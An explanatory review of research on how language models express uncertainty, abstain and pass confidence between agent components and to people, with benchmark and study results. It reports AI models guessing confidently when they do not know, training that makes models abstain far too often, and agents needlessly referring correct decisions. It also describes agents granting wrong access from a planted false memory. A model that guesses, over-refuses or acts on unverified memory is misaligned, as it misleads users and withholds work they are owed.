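If this holds generally, training won't teach a model to notice an error that it makes every time, unless the training questions covered similar errors. A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and Yax and colleagues suggest that there may be no internal difference between the two. Suppose a popular forum post has taught the model to recommend repair C for the wrong fault. Training it to predict its accuracy on medical questions would leave its confidence in C high. Training it on a log of its past advice about the same software might lower that confidence, because it could learn that this advice usually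 fails, but it still wouldn't have found anything wrong with this particular recommendation. Repeated sampling also misses errors that the model makes every time.

Consistency is still useful. Even on the medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, and the better a model is, the more often its consistent answers are right. The models in the experiment were also small and heavily compressed, and they made their predictions before seeing any answer. A model that has written out its reasoning, as in RLCR, could detect an error in it. But RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar questions as on HotpotQA, which is consistent with trained confidence depending partly on having seen similar questions.

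### Asking a model to hold back

A model that reports its doubt may still answer. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, which tests whether models abstain when, for example, a question lacks necessary information or rests on a false premise. According to Damani and colleagues, it showed that language models struggled to abstain when they should, and that training them to reason often made them worse at it. Training that gives no reward for "I don't know" would produce that effect.

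The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence, give it five principles such as "do not make assumptions without evidence", and tell it the payoff for each outcome. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. A model that maximised its average payoff would answer only if its confidence were above 70%.

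Whenever a model abstains, the researchers then make it give its best guess, so they can count the right answers it withheld. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Share of errors withheld | Share of right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
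| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |

The simple instruction made the model's answers the most reliable, but only by making it withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. Given the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM avoided this problem. Compared with an external threshold on stated confidence, it did slightly worse on GPT-5 mini but better on the other two models that Zong and colleagues tested. I-CALM's error rate of 36% was also above the 30% or less expected from a calibrated model that followed the announced payoffs.

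### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can also train models to prefer abstaining to answering wrongly, for example by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can teach a model to abstain far too much. Early in training, many groups of responses to a question contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions always score above the average for those groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to answer better. If it starts to abstain every time, all its responses get the same score, and training can no longer correct it.

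Their own method, KARL, makes the reward depend on whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one response in the group is right, abstaining is scored the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns a full point. In the first stage of training, the model is rewarded only for right answers on some questions, which gives it time to improve before it learns to abstain. The table shows results per 100 questions for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The last two columns score these results with different penalties for a wrong answer.

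| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, 1 point off per error | Score, 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but a prompt allows abstention | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Points for right answers only | 56.3 | 0 | 43.7 | +12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | +23.4 | +0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | +26.0 | −7.4 |

Compared with the model that always answers, the model with fixed rewards gave 21 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones. KARL gave 14 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones, so it avoided more errors for each right answer it lost. But it still made more errors in total than the model with fixed rewards, so it scores lower when the penalty for an error is more than 1.5 points.

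This follows from KARL's reward, which gives a model nothing extra for abstaining even on a question it gets right in only one of eight attempts. The reward therefore favours guessing. That may suit a trivia game, but an agent that could wipe a server's disk needs a reward that reflects how much harm a mistake would do.

### A separate component that decides what to show

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a second component to decide which of its answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published in October 2026, compares the two approaches with a baseline on Qwen3-14B. The baseline asks the model whether its own answer is true, corrects the probability it gives using past outcomes, and releases the answer if the corrected probability exceeds a threshold. The second component is a copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.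 It estimates the probability that an answer is right and applies the same threshold. For the other approach, the researchers trained the model itself to answer or abstain, with rewards that depended on the threshold in most versions.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector released 30.9% of the answers, compared with 20.2% for the baseline, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, the agent got about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between four and five wrong ones in both cases. The selector must have learned something from the questions and answers themselves, because using the same 8,000 marked examples to correct the baseline's probability brought no improvement.

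Even the selector withheld many right answers. At the same thresholds, using the baseline's uncorrected probability to decide which answers to release let through about 46 right answers and 25 wrong ones per 100 questions. The selector released roughly 21 fewer wrong answers, but also roughly 19 fewer right ones. That trade is worthwhile at these thresholds, where the penalty for an error is about 1.9 or 5.7 times the reward for a right answer, but not if the penalty is small.

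Training the model itself gave no clear benefit, because the results varied so much between repeated runs that the researchers couldn't tell whether any of their changes had helped. One difficulty is that if every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount. The differences between the rewards stay the same, so the model gets no signal that it should have abstained. This is the reverse of the difficulty that Gao and colleagues describe. The experiment used 504 training questions, and a larger one might well succeed.

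The researchers also tested the methods on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, without retraining or recalibrating anything, and none clearly beat a model that always abstains. The selector still ranked answers better than the baseline did, with a discrimination score of 0.79 against 0.65. But at the 65% threshold, 46% of the answers it released were marked wrong, when at most 35% should have been. This was partly because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the expected ones. After people checked a sample and the researchers corrected those marks, the selector's average score was still slightly below zero. As with Yax and colleagues, what the system had learned about its errors worked best on questions like those it had trained on.

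### AA-Omniscience in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used small models or cheap ones. For the leading commercial models, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gives some idea of how much has changed. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them that it is better to abstain than to give a wrong answer. The net score is

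100 × (right answers − wrong answers)/(all questions)

Partly right answers and abstentions score 0. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence.

In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by abstaining on every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the most right answers, 39% each, but lost that advantage by guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out days later and took the lead with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, although it too guessed on nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

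By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led a new version of the benchmark with a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In the table, the share of wrong answers and the two Claude models' hallucination rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 49% |
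| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 53% | about 41% | 13 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

The net scores of the two versions aren't directly comparable, because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on v1.1, so easier questions can't explain the rise from 13 to 67.

The last column shows the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully right, including abstentions. When Fable 5.2 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time, which doesn't mean that 57% of all its answers were wrong. As a model learns more facts, the questions it still can't answer correctly get harder, and its rate can rise even while it makes far fewer errors.

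Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best result on this measure, with a rate of 4%. A headline in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls it "the least likely to hallucinate". That is true in the sense that it rarely guesses when it lacks the answer. But a model could get a rate of 0% by never answering, and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%.

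The two companies' models seem to have improved in different ways. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, the share of right answers more than doubled, but the model became no more likely to abstain when it didn't know. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, the hallucination rate fell from 88% to 4%. The change of questions is very unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the newer model must abstain far more readily. This could be because of its training or because it follows the instruction better.

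The model an agent should prefer again depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was below Fable 5.2's, and because it gave so few wrong answers, it can't have got more than about 65% of the questions right. If each error lost 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2 would score 43. Carbon would beat that as long as it got about half of the questions right.

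## What happens to recorded confidence as it passes between components and to people?

Even a model that reports its doubt accurately usually does only one step of a longer job. Suppose the repair agent reads the error log, names the fault, searches for repairs, picks one and writes the command that runs it. Suppose also that each of these five steps is right 90% of the time, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. Other assumptions would give very different figures.

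| How the errors behave | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent | 59% |
| Always together, because one garbled log misleads every step | 90% |
| Never together, so each step ruins a different tenth of the jobs | 50% |
| Independent, and a check after each step catches and fixes 80% of them | 90% |
| The same, but the check misses every error that comes from a belief it shares with the step (half of them) | 73% |

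The last row is probably the most realistic for an agent that uses the same language model to do the work and to check it.

Multiplying the scores gives the right answer if each one is the probability that a step is right *given* that all the earlier steps were right. Developers rarely have such figures because they tend to test components separately. Multiplication also magnifies miscalibration. If a model states 95% confidence at each of five steps but is right 70% of the time, the product is 77%, while the true probability is 17% if errors are independent. The product also falls whenever the agent adds a step, even a useful one. Adding a trial on a spare server, scored at 90%, would lower the product from 59% to 53%, so an agent that ranks plans by their products will tend to prefer plans without checks. Counting how often whole jobs of this kind succeed avoids these problems but requires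 a long log.

### A clean command from an undecided component

Often a component passes on only its decision, so there is no score to multiply. A search engine takes one query, and a form field takes one value. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two components each choose among three search queries.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Entropy |
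|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure component | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.33 bits |
| Nearly undecided component | 36% | 34% | 30% | 1.58 bits |

Both send query 1, so anything the next component calculates from that query alone must be the same in both cases. Because the query is also well formed, the next component is likely to treat it as more reliable than it is. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering.

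The next component can still judge the search results for itself. Shi and colleagues accept this, but point out that doing so produces a new estimate and doesn't recover the doubt behind the query. The new estimate may still be better, since the first component can be confident but wrong.

The main experiment used a small model, Qwen-1.5B, to answer HotpotQA questions with a web-search tool. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and labelled the question uncertain if the answers had high semantic entropy. A second component then received one of four kinds of handoff and had to judge from it whether the first had been uncertain.

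| What the second component received | Discrimination (AUROC) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and the first model's internal activity | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Passing on only the answer evidently leaves out much of the doubt behind it. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because elsewhere the paper counts about 79% of its questions as highly uncertain. If the same cut-off applied here, a component that called every question uncertain would have matched the accuracy in the third row. The experiment also measured only whether the second component could detect doubt, not whether the system then made fewer mistakes.

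Shi and colleagues argue that a single confidence score is not enough to record or pass on, because it doesn't show where the doubt comes from, so the next component lacks the information to choose a response.

But the experiment adds little to this argument. The "uncertain" labels were based on semantic entropy, a single number, so a handoff that included that number would have let the second component identify nearly every uncertain question. The low result for scores therefore shows that the particular score tested was poor.

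They propose attaching some of the first model's internal activity, which they call latent uncertainty, to each decision. A probe could convert this activity into a risk score, which is again a single number. The system could instead turn it into a few vectors that the second model receives along with its input, or pass the activations on directly. The last two options require compatible models and access to the internals of both, which rules out most commercial models.

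Activations also make the system harder to audit. An engineer who investigates a failed repair can read "two sources conflict" in a log, but can't interpret a list of activations. Activations in an old memory entry may also be useless once the developer replaces the model that produced them. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a readable summary where people need to inspect the system. But the agent would then act on the vectors while the engineer reads a summary that might not match them. In their example, the component could instead send query 1 and log "36%, with two alternatives at 34% and 30%", which is simpler and would keep everything that matters.

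### How a model's error becomes its evidence

Losing recorded uncertainty can do more damage when the same model later reads its own output, because a language model continues text in a way that fits what came before, including its own mistakes.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed this in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions that the models couldn't reliably answer in one step, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then had to justify it. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, for example, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor. Overall, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims it had made in support of wrong answers, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. (For the primes, the right reply to the checking question was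 always "no", so a habit of saying no may account for part of this.)

Prompting the models to think step by step sharply reduced their errors. But when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it had usually relied on a claim that it could identify as false in other contexts.

These models are old, and current reasoning models work through a problem before answering. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar effect in newer models on long runs of an easy task, looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. According to the summary of these results in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), errors in a model's history caused further errors regardless of the model's size, but letting the model reason in writing removed the effect.

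Other remedies did less well. Telling models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem, and taking a majority vote among several attempts barely helped Gemma 3 12B. Showing the model only its most recent steps helped considerably, but that only works if the older steps no longer matter. It wouldn't suit the repair agent, which needs a record of the repairs it has already tried.

If a single error ruins the job, further errors do not change the success rate. The tendency of one error to lead to more matters when a later step could have corrected the first, because the model is then less likely to correct it.

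### Confident answers from false context

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested how false text affects a model's measured uncertainty. For 3,000 questions with supporting passages, they had another model write a version of each passage with plausible errors. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, the true passage and the false passage.

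True passages made most answers consistently right, and false ones made many consistently wrong. On questions that a model usually got right on its own but usually got wrong after reading the false passage, its uncertainty stayed low or fell. Higher uncertainty would have been better, since the passage contradicted what the model had learned. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest uncertainty of the three models on these questions.

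A model that takes its answer from a passage has little uncertainty about which words come next, and the researchers calculated uncertainty from the scores of those words. They also looked at the most confident parts of each answer, which makes low uncertainty more likely. The low uncertainty correctly reflects what the passage states, but it doesn't show whether the passage is true.

Zhou and colleagues then trained probes to detect wrong answers, which generally did better than token probabilities. But they seem to have tested the probes only on questions without added passages, so it isn't clear that the probes would detect errors caused by false context.

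### When the agent stores a guess

An agent's memory is one source of such context. Suppose the agent samples ten answers about the fault and only six recommend repair C, as in the earlier example, giving a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits. The agent stores one reply, "Repair C fixes this fault."

A week later the fault returns. The agent retrieves the entry, adds it to the prompt and samples ten more answers. If the model treats the entry as Zhou's models treated the false passages, nearly all ten will recommend C, and the entropy will be close to zero. Repeated sampling could have exposed the guess on the first day, but now it would make the guess look nearly certain. If the agent saves the new answer as well, its memory will contain two agreeing entries that both come from the same guess.

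Researchers have observed most of the links in this chain separately. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agent systems stored after the agent proposed something and the user never responded. When the agents stored these proposals, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. A false memory can also override a model's own reasoning. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent recognised that the answer to a maths problem was 61, but it had learned from a misleading memory to double the result, so it answered 122.

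*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. After each failed attempt, the agent wrote itself a note to read before the next one. In 16 of the 50 tasks that required at least one note, the agent kept writing nearly the same note, and none of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks mentioned the right object. One agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the task every time.

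When the researchers erased the notes, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try, rather than after seven or eight attempts. It failed the other 14 even without notes, so the notes may not have been the main obstacle in those tasks. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5. The later GPT-4o-mini always named the right object but solved only the same two tasks.

The most effective remedy was to have software, rather than the model, make the diagnosis. The software extracted the failed actions from the log and put them in the prompt, and 86% of the notes then named the right object. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks.

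### Labels that models ignore

Kwon tested the effect of labelling stored claims on agents that decide whether to grant a user access to a system. The agent's memory wrongly stated that the user was an administrator, and in some runs this memory was labelled as unverified. Kwon also ran the test with a correct memory, to see how often the label made the agent refer a decision to someone else unnecessarily.

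| Model | Wrong grants, no label | Wrong grants, "unverified" label | Needless referrals, "unverified" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The label did nothing to stop wrong grants in two of the models, and it made the two Claude models refer many decisions they could have made correctly. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory eliminated wrong grants, but only because the agents then referred every decision, including those where the memory was right.

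The wording of the claim mattered much more than its source. Attributing the claim to a forged "system of record" made no difference, since the agents already acted on a bare assertion. Changing the wording to "Alice is *probably* an admin" eliminated wrong grants in the Claude models and cut them by roughly half or more in the others. Most models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion.

Kwon's scenarios are few and hand-made, but they suggest that a language model may ignore C's entry, "no trials, one language model's reply", if the agent simply includes it in the prompt. It is safer for the software to read the source field and lower C's score itself.

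Checking a second source helped more than any label. When the agents could check the memory against a staff directory, the three models Kwon tested made every decision correctly. That directory was always right, unlike real directories. The equivalent for repair C would be a trial on a spare server.

An agent can also try to repair its memory. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 467 wrong answers from a system that remembers conversations and images, and traced 394 of them to the stage where the error began. In 62% of these, the error began while the system was writing, updating or retrieving a record, before it composed its answer. In one case, a record labelled a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. An answer that cites this record looks well supported, and will pass a check that compares it only with the cited record. Their repair method works backwards from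 the answer through earlier versions of the record and, if necessary, rewrites the record from the original conversation, provided the system has kept it.

### Wrong advice and the disappearance of "I don't know"

An AI system also hands off to people when it gives them advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant received six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see advice from a language model.

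The researchers deliberately used wrong advice. They chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and in most of the experiments they showed wrong replies saved earlier. Newer models got many of the same questions right. The results therefore don't show whether AI advice makes people less accurate in general.

In one experiment, participants without advice declined to answer 44% of the questions, and those who could ask for advice declined 3%. Across the later experiments, in the groups with no money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without advice and 9.2% with it. People with access to advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

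Financial incentives helped a little. In one of the experiments, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 41% | 27% | 32% | −0.5 cents |
| Advice available | 8% | 16% | 76% | −6 cents |

Without money at stake, people with access to advice declined only 2% of the questions. The financial incentive also made them ask for advice less often. But they would still have done much better by declining every question.

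In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the effect was about as large. Without money at stake, people declined 35% of questions when they saw no advice and 1% when they saw it.

Some of this behaviour seems reasonable, since it is sensible to follow an adviser who is usually right, and the participants had little way to know that this one was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether reliable advice has the same effect. They also didn't vary how sure the advice sounded, so the experiments don't show whether honestly expressing doubt would have brought back some of the "I don't know" answers.

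### Does the reason for doubt matter to the person who reviews it?

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs about two scenarios in which an AI system hands over a case because its confidence is low. In one, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour any of them. In the other, the system's training data included few similar patients. These scenarios correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, though the survey didn't use those terms.

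About 60% of the clinicians said the two situations call for a fundamentally different approach to the review, and another 10% saw minor differences. About 23% would approach both the same way, and the rest were unsure. The clinicians also chose what the system should show them.

| What the system should show | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
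| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Anything else, including a decision marked "low confidence" | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The shift between the columns is large, but even for the unfamiliar patient, no majority favoured withholding the system's suggestions. Respondents were asked whether the scenarios were "meaningfully different situations", which may have encouraged them to see a difference. Most came from a single university hospital system, and their preferences may not match what helps clinicians prescribe well.

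People can be held more responsible for a decision if they were shown that the system had low confidence. When the clinicians imagined that a patient had been harmed after a human reviewer agreed with the system, they held the reviewer slightly more responsible if the system's reported confidence had been low rather than high.

### Numbers, words, reasons or competing options

Suppose the agent hands the decision about the server to an engineer. It could express its doubt about repair C in four ways.

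| Form | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Number | C has a 70% chance of working. |
| Words | C may work. |
| Reason | Nobody has tried C. One language model suggested it. |
| Competing options | B worked 90 times in 100, A worked 2 times in 2, and C is untried. |

A number is the easiest form of confidence to compare with a threshold, but it misleads if it isn't calibrated. On a scale where 3 meant "about as safe as a system that never hands over cases", the clinicians gave an average of 3.7 to a system that hands over cases using calibrated confidence and 2.1 to one that uses uncalibrated confidence, so on average they considered the uncalibrated system less safe than one that never hands over cases.

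Words are quick to read, but people may not agree on what they mean, and even official scales define "likely" differently. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, a description in words gave a software component more information than a score did, but that isn't evidence about people. In both scenarios, at most 16% of the clinicians wanted to see a decision marked only with the words "low confidence".

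If the engineer knows the reason for the doubt, they know what to do next, which in this case is to try C somewhere harmless. The survey offers some indirect support, since most of the clinicians said the cause of the doubt would change their review. But the software should take the reason from the log, because a language model may invent one.

When several treatments were defensible, the clinicians clearly preferred to see competing options, which let the reviewer compare the evidence instead of accepting or rejecting a single suggestion. But a list can make weak options look respectable or omit the right one. In the film experiments, displaying an answer almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. That is a reason to take seriously the clinicians who wanted to see only the patient's data when a case was beyond the system's competence.

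Neither study measured whether any of these forms reduces people's mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same mix of right and wrong advice in each form, and count both the errors they avoid and the good advice they reject.
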